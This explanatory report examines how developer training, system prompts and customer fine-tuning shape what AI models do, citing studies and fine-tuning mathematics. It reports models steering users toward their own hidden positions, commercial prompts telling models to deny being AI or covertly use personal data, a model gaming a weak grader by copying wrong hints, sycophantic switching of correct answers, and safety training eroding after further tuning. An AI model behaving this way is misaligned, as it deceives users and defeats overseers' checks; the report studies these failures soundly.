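No system prompt covers every situation, and training determines what the model does in the rest. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured one consequence of this. They assembled 220 questions with no correct answer, each with two opposing responses, on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. They gave the questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

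The researchers first made each model choose a side and treated that choice as the model's own position. Then, in fresh conversations, they tried three kinds of request. In the first, the user asked for the strongest argument for a given side. In the second, someone else had asked the user the question, and the user wanted help thinking it through. In the third, the user faced the decision personally and wanted advice. In the second and third, the user also mentioned leaning toward one side. Two other AI models scored how strongly each reply favored either side, on a scale from −4 to +4.

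Each question produced two scores, one for each side the user might ask for or lean toward. Suppose a model prefers side A, and positive scores favor A. Its reply scores +3 when the user leans toward A and −1 when the user leans toward B. The average, +1, measures how strongly the model's own position affects its replies, and half the difference, 2, measures how far they follow the user.

When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so almost perfectly. They averaged 3.87 out of 4 for following the request across all topics, and their own positions had almost no influence. When users wanted help thinking a question through, every model followed them less and pushed its own position more. When users wanted advice on their own decision, the average score for following them fell by another half a point.

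On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly went along with the user's view, while Grok 4.6 tended to push its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their policy replies. A firm that tested only their ordinary replies would have found these two nearly identical, but when the researchers forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%.

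When users wanted help thinking a question through, models criticized the user's view one-sidedly in 46% of replies when they disagreed with it and in 16% when they agreed. In 85% of these one-sided critiques, the model never mentioned that it had a view of its own.

The models pushed their views more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy, but some of the topics were purely commercial. One was whether to build a software service with REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. Qwen3.8-27B chose REST. It argued flawlessly for GraphQL on request, but when a user who leaned toward GraphQL wanted help deciding, it made the case for REST. If a company deployed this model as a coding assistant and never mentioned the subject in its prompt, the model could still steer the company's engineers toward REST.

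Every model can argue either side when asked, so Pradhan and colleagues infer that developers set the strength of this pull in training, deliberately or not. This seems reasonable, but their causal evidence covers only the three open-weight models. They could read each of these models' own position from its internal activity, and in two of them they could reverse the advice by altering that activity. They also used only one English template for each kind of request and had AI models do the scoring.

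The study used no system prompts, so it doesn't directly measure a customer firm's control, but it suggests where that control is strong. If a hospital tells its copy of the model to write the best possible appeal and an insurer tells its copy to write the best possible defense of a denial, the same model can probably do both jobs well. If both firms ask only whether a treatment is justified, their answers may well reflect the same trained inclination. This remains a guess, because the study's 220 questions didn't include insurance claims.

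### What companies put in their prompts

A prompt can also make the model work against the person using it. Lin and colleagues audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, taken from public collections of leaked or published prompts. An AI model proposed labels for individual instructions, trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as working against users only if all three agreed.

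Only 74 (3%) of the 2,420 labels in the final set marked instructions that worked against users, but these came from 34 of the 88 products. One prompt told the model never to say it was an AI. Another told it to subtly work users' personal information into its replies and never reveal that it was accessing that information. A third told it to steer conversations in new directions without being asked. Nearly every product also had at least one instruction that protected users, often in the same prompt as a harmful one.

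The trend is mostly encouraging. The share of products with a harmful instruction peaked at 67% in early 2025 and fell to 29% by the end of the year. Prompts also became much longer, and the average number of protective instructions more than doubled.

These figures are weak evidence about a typical insurer or hospital, because the sample consists of products whose prompts had leaked or been published, and many of them are the developers' own chatbots. The most common complaint was about users' control over what the AI does. It was partly about coding assistants that act without asking for confirmation, and some programmers may want them to. Anthropic's prompts came out best, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions and 0.1 harmful ones per product, but Anthropic's Claude proposed the labels. The human reviewers reduce the concern that Claude favored its own developer, but don't entirely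 remove it.

The audit also examined only the wording of the prompts, not whether models obeyed them, which depends on the underlying model. If Anthropic's training works as intended, Claude will admit to being an AI when a user sincerely asks, even if a firm has told it never to. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that an explicit instruction can override, although its ban on manipulation limits what a firm can tell the model to say.

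### Is the developer still a principal?

OpenAI says customers can shape most of what they care about. It says it imposes root-level rules only when it believes the whole range of customers and users needs them. It also forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI, so a model shouldn't push somebody toward a paid plan they don't need. If the models comply, OpenAI keeps its authority over them but doesn't use it to compete with customers over what the models do.

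Critics can point out that the developer stays involved in several ways. For example, OpenAI may add system messages that outrank the firm's prompt. The firm may not know that these messages exist, in which case it can't adjust its prompt to account for them. This is close to what Stocker and Lehr mean by a shadow principal, except that here the firm is the one that may overestimate its control.

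The developer can also change the defaults. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI retired much of its guidance on style, including passages about loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objected that these were never just matters of style. A firm that relied on such defaults could find the next version of the model colder or less curious, even if its prompt stayed the same. If the firm noticed the change, it could ask for those qualities in its prompt.

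In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. This should make the models more useful, and it spares firms from having to anticipate every case. It also gives the developer's training more influence over how the models behave in the cases a firm's instructions don't cover.

A system prompt gives a firm something close to its own agent for attributes the firm can describe and check, such as which topics the model discusses, which coverage policy it applies, or whose case it argues. The firm has much less control over attributes it didn't think to mention. A prompt also can't supply an ability the model lacks. One of the audited prompts told the model to "NEVER lie or make things up", which may make a model more careful but can't enable it to identify which of its claims are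 false.

The developer's continued control over the model can also be useful. A larger reward can outweigh an ordinary one, but no customer can override a root-level rule by paying more, provided the training works. Such rules can protect qualities that no customer pays for. An insurer, for example, has little reason to reward a model for guarding the privacy of people outside the conversation, but OpenAI can require it everywhere. Because the rules are fixed, they can also frustrate customers with legitimate reasons for an exception, and they have led to disputes over government use.

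Fixed limits work best against serious harms that a developer can describe in advance, and are much less effective against omissions. An insurer's prompt could tell the model to assess only the criterion named in each request, so that it never mentions other grounds for approval. Neither company clearly prohibits such an instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer useful information, but it lets a firm's legitimate business reasons outweigh that goal, and the insurer could say that it wants short answers.

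## What customer fine-tuning rewards and what it leaves as it was

Unlike a prompt, customer fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. A firm can fine-tune a model by giving it sample answers to copy, by choosing between pairs of answers, or by scoring the model's own answers. Only scoring comes close to the pay schedules in the economic models.

### Examples, comparisons and graders

In supervised fine-tuning, the firm supplies prompts and the answers it wants. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives each token in those answers. Nobody scores the model's own attempts. The model learns to imitate whatever is in the examples, including features the firm never thought about. If an insurer trains on thousands of old determinations whose writers never mentioned other grounds for approval, its copy of the model will probably learn not to mention them either.

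In preference tuning, the firm supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a simple version that OpenAI also offers. They assume that each answer has a hidden score and that people pick the higher-scoring answer more often when the gap is larger, for example 73% of the time when the gap is 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and the change is stronger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order.

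In reinforcement fine-tuning, the firm supplies prompts and a grader. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the system samples several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, a grader can check for an exact match with a known answer, measure similarity to one, run a short Python program, use another AI model with written scoring instructions, or combine these methods with weights.

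In its worked example, OpenAI trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score depends on choosing correctly between "yes", "no" and "needs review". The other half depends on the explanation, which a second model scores from 0 to 1. An explanation that is correct but leaves out the available compliance reports gets 0.75. A firm can therefore reward completeness if it thinks to include it in the scoring.

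| Method | What the firm supplies | What training increases |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with the answers it wants | The probability of those answers |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers with the better one marked | The probability of the better answer relative to the worse one |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Prompts and a grader | The average score of the model's own answers, often minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model |

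Each method can change all of the model's parameters or only a small added set. The usual way to do the latter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W + (α/r)·BA

Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets how much the addition counts. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but with r = 16 the two thin matrices together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), a study of machine translation for languages with little training data, used this rank for reinforcement fine-tuning of two small Qwen models. A host can keep one frozen reference model in memory and add each customer's adapter (the pair of thin matrices) as requests come in. Two firms may then be running the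 same reference parameters on the same machine, each with a private addition less than 1% as large.

### Why a grader comes closest to exclusive agency

A grader scores each result, and training changes the model according to that score. No other customer's grader affects the score, so *n* is 1 in Dixit's formula. An insurer and a hospital could start from the same reference model and use opposite graders without weakening each other's incentives. The arrangement also resembles the separable contracts that Bhaskar and colleagues studied.

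Sample answers show what the firm wants but not how much it would give up to get it. A grader can include such trade-offs, for example by taking off a quarter of a point for an overlong answer. The firm can also use a grader to make rewards and penalties larger, which it can't do with a prompt.

The developer still keeps some control. OpenAI screens the training data, tests the finished model in 13 safety categories, and blocks deployment if the model fails too often in any of them. A firm that wants an AI model as its grader must pick from nine, all made by OpenAI, so part of the reward comes from a model whose inclinations OpenAI trained. If the scoring instructions don't cover some attribute, the grading model may still favor one kind of answer over another, and the firm would be rewarding a preference it never chose. OpenAI is also winding the service down and will accept no new self-serve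 fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

### Reward minus divergence

The standard objective for this kind of training, which Rafailov and colleagues also start from, is to choose the model π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward r for answers y to the firm's prompts x. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities move further apart. β sets the penalty's weight.

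To find the best solution for a single prompt, suppose training could set the probability of every answer freely. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

must be the same for all answers. Rearranging gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. The new probability of an answer is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

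In this formula, 1/β corresponds to incentive power. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). The table shows the effect on right answers that start out common, fairly rare or very rare.

| β | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
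| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.86 adds 0.76 to the expected reward and creates a divergence of 1.58. At β = 1 the penalty would also be 1.58, more than the reward gained, but at β = 0.25 it is only 0.40.

The correspondence with incentive power in economics is loose, because β could just as well be called the cost of effort. Dixit's agent chooses effort s/k, the bonus rate divided by the cost of effort, and here the log odds rise by r/β. Only the ratio matters in either case, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

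The same incentive also produces very different results in different models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes pass/fail graders in detail. In its analysis, reaching 90% correct answers takes a β of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. An answer the reference model never gives stays at zero probability however large the reward. OpenAI likewise tells customers that reinforcement fine-tuning can't help a model that never succeeds at the task.

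Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty, which are also reasons for a firm not to make β tiny. The penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answers for which the scores are accurate, and it stops the model from settling on a single high-scoring answer. The first reason resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for weak incentives when the principal can measure only part of what it values. Dixit's reason for weak incentives, the agent's dislike of risk, doesn't apply to a model.

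The objective can also be written as

E[ r(y) + β · log π_ref(y) ] + β · H(π)

where H, the entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its answers. The brackets contain two payment schedules added together, as in Bernheim and Whinston's model of common agency. The firm wrote the first. The second pays the model for giving answers that the reference model would have been likely to give, and the developer set it by training that model. So the developer remains a principal even when the grader is entirely private, with a weight of β.

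### Attributes the grader ignores

Dividing the ideal probability of one answer by that of another makes Z disappear:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

If the two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. The developer's schedule alone then determines how likely one answer is relative to the other.

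Suppose an insurer's grader gives a score of 1 for a correct finding on one coverage criterion and 0 for a wrong one. The reference model is right half the time, and a tenth of both its right and its wrong answers mention another ground for approving the treatment. With β at 0.25, the ideal solution is as follows.

| Answer | Reference model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right, mentions the other ground | 5% | 9.8% |
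| Right, doesn't mention it | 45% | 88.4% |
| Wrong, mentions the other ground | 5% | 0.2% |
| Wrong, doesn't mention it | 45% | 1.6% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 98%, and the share of answers that mention the other ground stays at 10%. With a smaller β, accuracy would get closer to 100% and that share would still be 10%. For any given prompt, ideal fine-tuning changes how often the model earns each score, but keeps the proportions among answers with the same score.

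Several other papers reach this result. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the ideal solution approaches the reference model with its failing answers filtered out. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that if a standard training method with the penalty converges, the best answers end up in their original proportions. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β doesn't make rare good answers more likely relative to common ones.

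Fine-tuning does change an attribute the grader ignores if that attribute is correlated with the score. Suppose the reference model mentions the other ground in 30% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, perhaps because reading the record carefully makes both the mention and a right answer more likely. Rewarding accuracy then raises the overall share from 20% to 30%, although the grader doesn't check for the mention. Correlation can also hurt the patient. If the insurer deducts a quarter of a point from long answers, and mentioning the other ground makes an answer long, the 10% in the table falls to about 4%.

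This prediction is milder than the multitask model's, in which paying for one task can draw effort away from another. In the fine-tuning formula, the divergence from changing two unrelated attributes is the sum of the separate divergences, so rewarding one doesn't increase the divergence needed to change the other. A neglected attribute therefore doesn't get worse, but exclusivity doesn't improve it either. If an insurer and a hospital tune the same reference model with opposite graders, their copies should still share any habit that doesn't affect either grader's scores.

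A firm can remove an inherited habit once it knows about it. GX-Chen and colleagues add extra reward to good answers that the reference model rarely gives, just enough to make them as likely as the common ones. For the insurer's right answers, where the ratio is nine to one and β is 0.25, the extra reward would be 0.55. In their experiments with language models and models of chemical structures, this made the outputs more varied with no loss of quality. But the method spreads probability over answers the grader already accepts. To favor one particular kind of answer, such as one that mentions other grounds, the firm would first have to recognize that kind.

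### Where real training departs from the formula

The equal-reward result depends on the penalty. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops it as too conservative for models that reason at length. A customer may not know whether the penalty applies. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists β among the settings for preference tuning, but OpenAI describes reinforcement fine-tuning to customers only as updates based on the grader's scores.

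Without the penalty, any mixture of right answers earns the maximum reward, so the result depends on the path training takes. Training favors answers that are already common, because it samples them, and so reinforces them, more often. In the simplest case, the model has three possible answers, with one adjustable number for each, and training takes tiny, exact steps. Suppose the answers start at 5% (right, mentions the other ground), 45% (right, doesn't mention it) and 50% (wrong). By the time accuracy reaches 98%, the ratio of the two right answers has gone from 9:1 to about 60:1, and the share that mentions the other ground has fallen below 2%, even though nothing penalized it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the narrowing to reward maximization itself, which the penalty only counteracts.

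*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a similar result in a language model, which is far more complicated than three adjustable numbers. A small model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct answers and 30% were copied hints. Since the grader rewarded both equally, the ideal solution would have kept them about equally common. After 20 rounds, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The paper analyzes an objective with no divergence penalty, which may partly explain the result.

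Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot, in general, reveal this kind of failure. The record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so the firm needs a second measure. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers against the true standard and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of test answers were correct.

Even with the penalty, a real model may be unable to reach the ideal solution. Dymetman argues that a language model can memorize one good answer more easily than it can spread its probability over all good answers in the right proportions. In his toy example, nine sequences pass the grader, but the model is too simple to represent the ideal mixture. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% of its probability on a single sequence. LoRA also restricts what a model can represent, so it might have a similar effect, or it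 might just leave the model closer to where it started.

A strong penalty can also limit what a model learns. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six values of β on a model with half a billion parameters. On a task called PantryPlan, the largest value, 0.3, kept solutions about as varied as at the start (0.93 on the paper's index, against 0.91 initially), and the model solved 83% of problems at least once in eight tries. On another task, MathIR, the same β cut that success rate to 21%, while a different method that reuses earlier correct solutions reached 82%. A firm can't assume that a β which protects unrewarded attributes on one task will let the model learn another.

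Training is also often short. One real job in OpenAI's documentation ran for 20 steps. At the step shown, the grader scored about 500 answers, so it probably scored around 10,000 in all. The run in *Reasoning over Grammar* took 600 steps. Stopping early usually leaves the model closer to the reference than the formula predicts, on both rewarded and ignored attributes.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, but the model uses the same parameters to answer all of them. An update that improves coverage decisions may therefore change, for better or worse, how the model writes letters to patients, even though training applied neither the reward nor the penalty to that task.

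### How much of an answer comes from fine-tuning

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured how much reinforcement learning with automatic graders changes a model by giving the original and trained models the same text and comparing their probabilities for the next token. The probabilities barely differed at more than 80% of positions in many cases, and at more than 98% in some, even without a penalty for diverging from the original model. The trained models still performed much better than the originals. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at far more positions, as one would expect of a method that copies everything in its examples.

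These figures suggest that two firms' copies, after reinforcement fine-tuning from the same reference model, would still match on most tokens. The few that differ could be the ones that matter, since "approve" and "deny" in a coverage decision differ by about one token.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, look inside the model instead. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to a running total. At each layer, the researchers calculate what the pretrained model would have added and call the rest the fine-tuning component. They sum both parts over all the layers and define the tuning contribution as

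‖fine-tuning‖ / ( ‖pretraining‖ + ‖fine-tuning‖ )

where the bars denote the size of each sum. The measure is zero if fine-tuning adds nothing to the processing of a prompt. It was much lower for ordinary web text than for chat conversations, which makes sense for models that developers had tuned for chat.

The component also affects the opinions the model expresses. When the researchers made it 25% larger in Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. Meta probably didn't set out to reward that agreement.

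These experiments concern developers' post-training, but a firm could apply the same calculation to its own copy and the reference model. The firm would need the parameters of both, which rules out closed models such as Claude or OpenAI's o4-mini. The calculation gives one number per prompt, so the firm could learn that its training had affected an answer, but not which attribute had changed.

### Gains on narrow tasks

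Fine-tuning can greatly improve the result a firm measures. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) used reinforcement fine-tuning to teach small open-weight models to work with large collections of software tools, and reports gains of 35% to 65%. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the average task score rose from 2.73 to 3.25 when a general-purpose AI judge supplied the rewards, and to 3.87 when the judging followed a specific rubric. Spelling out what counts as good work more than doubled the gain, though the runs may have differed in other ways, such as which model did the judging.

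Whether a change counts as a gain depends on the measure. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on about 150 examples of grading short answers.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of true cases the model finds) | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Precision (share of the model's positive calls that are right) | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| F1 (a combined score for the two) | 0.68 | 0.73 |
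| Accuracy (share of all calls that are right) | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The researchers report the higher F1 as an improvement. A firm that cares mostly about false alarms would consider the tuned model worse, because a quarter of its positive calls are wrong, up from about one in sixteen before tuning. An insurer using it to screen claims for fraud would wrongly flag many more honest claims.

Both studies used small models in research settings, so they are only a rough guide to what a hospital or an insurer would gain. OpenAI advises customers to check first that qualified experts, working independently, agree on the right answers. If they don't, it warns, the task may be too ambiguous. Experts usually agree on a billing code, but they often disagree on how generously to read an unclear record, which is where an insurer and a hospital most want different agents. A firm can still write a grader for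 that task, but the grader will reward answers that match one person's reading of the record, or the grading model's.

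## What customized copies inherit from shared training

A firm that fine-tunes a model starts from parameters that pretraining and the developer's post-training have already shaped. If fine-tuning changes only what the firm's grader scores, every customer's copy should still show the effects of both stages. It matters which stage a fault comes from, because a developer can revise its post-training for the next version, and a firm with an open-weight model can redo it, but repeating pretraining is far more expensive.

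Researchers can separate the stages of training only in open-weight models, and most of their experiments use small models. Applying the results to a closed model such as Claude is an extrapolation.

### Different base models, same training data

Researchers can test what pretraining contributes by training two different base models on the same data and seeing whether they end up alike. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with reward models, which are language models retrained to output a score instead of text. Developers use them as graders in post-training.

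The researchers had the reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

To check that this result wasn't a fluke, the researchers tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. They compared the scores of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "ability") and communion (such as "family" and "friends"). Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized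 and a matter of degree. On average, the top ten answers from Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already differed in the same way, so the difference goes back to pretraining. Christian and colleagues also ran the fine-tuning formula backward. For any two models π₁ and π₂, it then gives the reward that would turn the first into the second:

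r(y) = β · log( π₂(y) / π₁(y) ) + constant

The researchers weighted each answer's reward by how likely the two models were to give it, because otherwise tokens that neither model would ever use would dominate the list. With this weighting, turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model would mean rewarding "Freedom" most and, apart from a formatting mark, penalizing "Love" most. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

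Finally, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap in values was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed constant. Closing most of the gap took about 100,000 preference pairs, and that was not enough with a third base model, Qwen. A gap also remained between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

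Few customer firms have 100,000 judged pairs of answers. If an insurer and a hospital each fine-tune the same base model on a few thousand examples, both copies will probably keep most of the base model's leanings. But the evidence is limited to one-word answers, and the training experiments covered only agency and communion.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the influence of the base model with that of the fine-tuning data. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset that went with each, then fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds.

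The researchers tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much to allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1. They then compared the models' 32 scores to see whether models are more alike when they share a base or when they share fine-tuning data.

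| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

A silhouette score is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The base model clearly mattered more than the data, but a score of 0.104 is still low. Models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base, which means that much of each profile came from other sources, including chance.

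T5 and OLMo also have different architectures, which could account for some of the effect. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned, and those two models have much more similar architectures.

Some of these biases barely existed before fine-tuning. One test measures whether a conclusion's believability sways a model's judgment of a logically valid argument. T5 scored −0.03 on it before fine-tuning and 0.50 afterward, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most of the models still moved in the same direction as before. A base model can therefore show almost no bias on a test and still influence the direction of the bias that appears after fine-tuning.

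### Where stereotypes sit in the network

Similar behavior before and after post-training could have different internal causes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied both the behavior and the causes. They measured social stereotypes in over 780 saved versions of open models. OLMo 2 1B acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of pretraining, while it was still learning basic language. Preferences for stereotypes tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words often appeared together in the pretraining text.

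To locate a stereotype inside a model, the researchers compared how probable the model found two sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". They did this three times. First they ran the model normally and recorded its internal activity. Then they added noise to the word "Italy", which removed the cue for the stereotype. Finally they kept the noise but restored the recorded activity at a single point in the network. The share of the original preference that comes back is

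(restored − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted)

where each term is the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence in that run. A value near 1 means that the restored point carries most of what produces the preference.

In three model families, the same points in the model mattered for stereotypes before and after post-training. The researchers also restored the post-trained model with activity recorded in the pretrained one, and vice versa. This worked about as well as using the model's own activity, so post-training had left the stereotypes in the same places and in nearly the same form.

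Post-training changed the strength of the models' biases somewhat. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and by 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. These models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The study covers developers' post-training, not customer fine-tuning. But a customer's training is usually much lighter, so it would probably change such a bias even less unless it targeted the bias directly.

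Some inherited biases are accidents of the random seed used in pretraining. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models whose pretraining differed only in that seed. The models' overall bias scores were close, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 percentage points. Two firms that customize the same model inherit the same accidental biases, whereas they would get different ones if each pretrained its own model.

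### Faults that appear in post-training

The evidence is different for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark ("I think the answer is C"), an irrelevant argument, or a fake earlier answer from the model itself. They counted how often models switched from the correct answer to the wrong one when the cue suggested it.

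| Model | Correct answers abandoned by the pretrained version | By the post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

The counts also depend on how many questions each model could answer initially, so a rate is a better measure. OLMo-2's developer published versions of the model from several stages of training. The version released after pretraining abandoned 5.3% of its correct answers, compared with 57.7% for the version released after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. This is only one model, but the increase is hard to explain as a habit simply carried over from pretraining.

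Qwen is the exception, possibly because its developer used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Those assistants' habits could have entered pretraining that way. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but couldn't test it.

A pretrained model might also register a cue without acting on it. To check, the researchers tried to use the pretrained model's internal activity to distinguish questions on which the post-trained model had followed the cue from those on which it had not. For most kinds of cue, this worked hardly better than it did with the cue removed. It worked noticeably better when the user openly suggested an answer, so pretrained models seem to register that cue.

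Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes sycophancy. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each major stage and found that sycophancy was typically well established by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Later training on human preferences is often blamed, but this result suggests it is probably not the main cause. OLMo-2's history fits that finding. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) lists separate studies that trace sycophancy to pretraining, to supervised fine-tuning and to preference training. In one of them, pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when simply challenged. Another found that instruction tuning mainly makes models hold to their answers more firmly.

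The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. Challenging an answer is different from hinting at one beforehand, and a pretrained model hasn't yet learned to treat part of its input as a user's opinion. Pretraining may also create the mechanisms behind sycophancy, which post-training then strengthens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports this with measurements of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The ten strongest heads in the later layers had almost identical effects in both versions (0.117 and 0.118), while the effects of the ten strongest heads in the earlier layers more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes work in which internal directions found early in pretraining,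 including one for sycophancy, still steered the post-trained models.

If this is right, a developer can reduce sycophancy for all its customers at once without repeating pretraining. Until it does, their copies share the fault, though it may bias them in different directions. An insurer's reviewer might open with "this looks like a denial to me", which would make that copy too willing to deny claims. A hospital's billing clerk might open with "we should be able to claim this", which would make the hospital's copy too willing to bill.

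A customer firm can try to train such habits out, but ordinary preference data may not remove them. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values and that preference training on widely used datasets hardly changes them, because the better and worse answers in those datasets express similar values. When the researchers built pairs of answers that differed sharply in values, preference training could override the values set by fine-tuning. If a hospital's pairs differ only in accuracy or layout, training on them is unlikely to make its copy less agreeable.

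### Returning to earlier behavior

Even when training changes a behavior, the change may not last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a model as a compressed version of all its training data. Their theory predicts that when the model is trained on new data, its fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare the datasets to springs in a row, where the same pull stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. Pretraining datasets are far larger than post-training datasets, so further training should first disturb what the model learned in post-training.

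Researchers tested this in two experiments. In the first, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

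The second experiment can't fully distinguish a return to old behavior from learning the bad examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, addressed this by following safety training with general instruction data unrelated to safety. The models still became less safe. Models that had learned to misbehave also lost most of the misbehavior after a few steps of harmless training. So the later training pulls models back toward their earlier behavior, whether that was good or bad.

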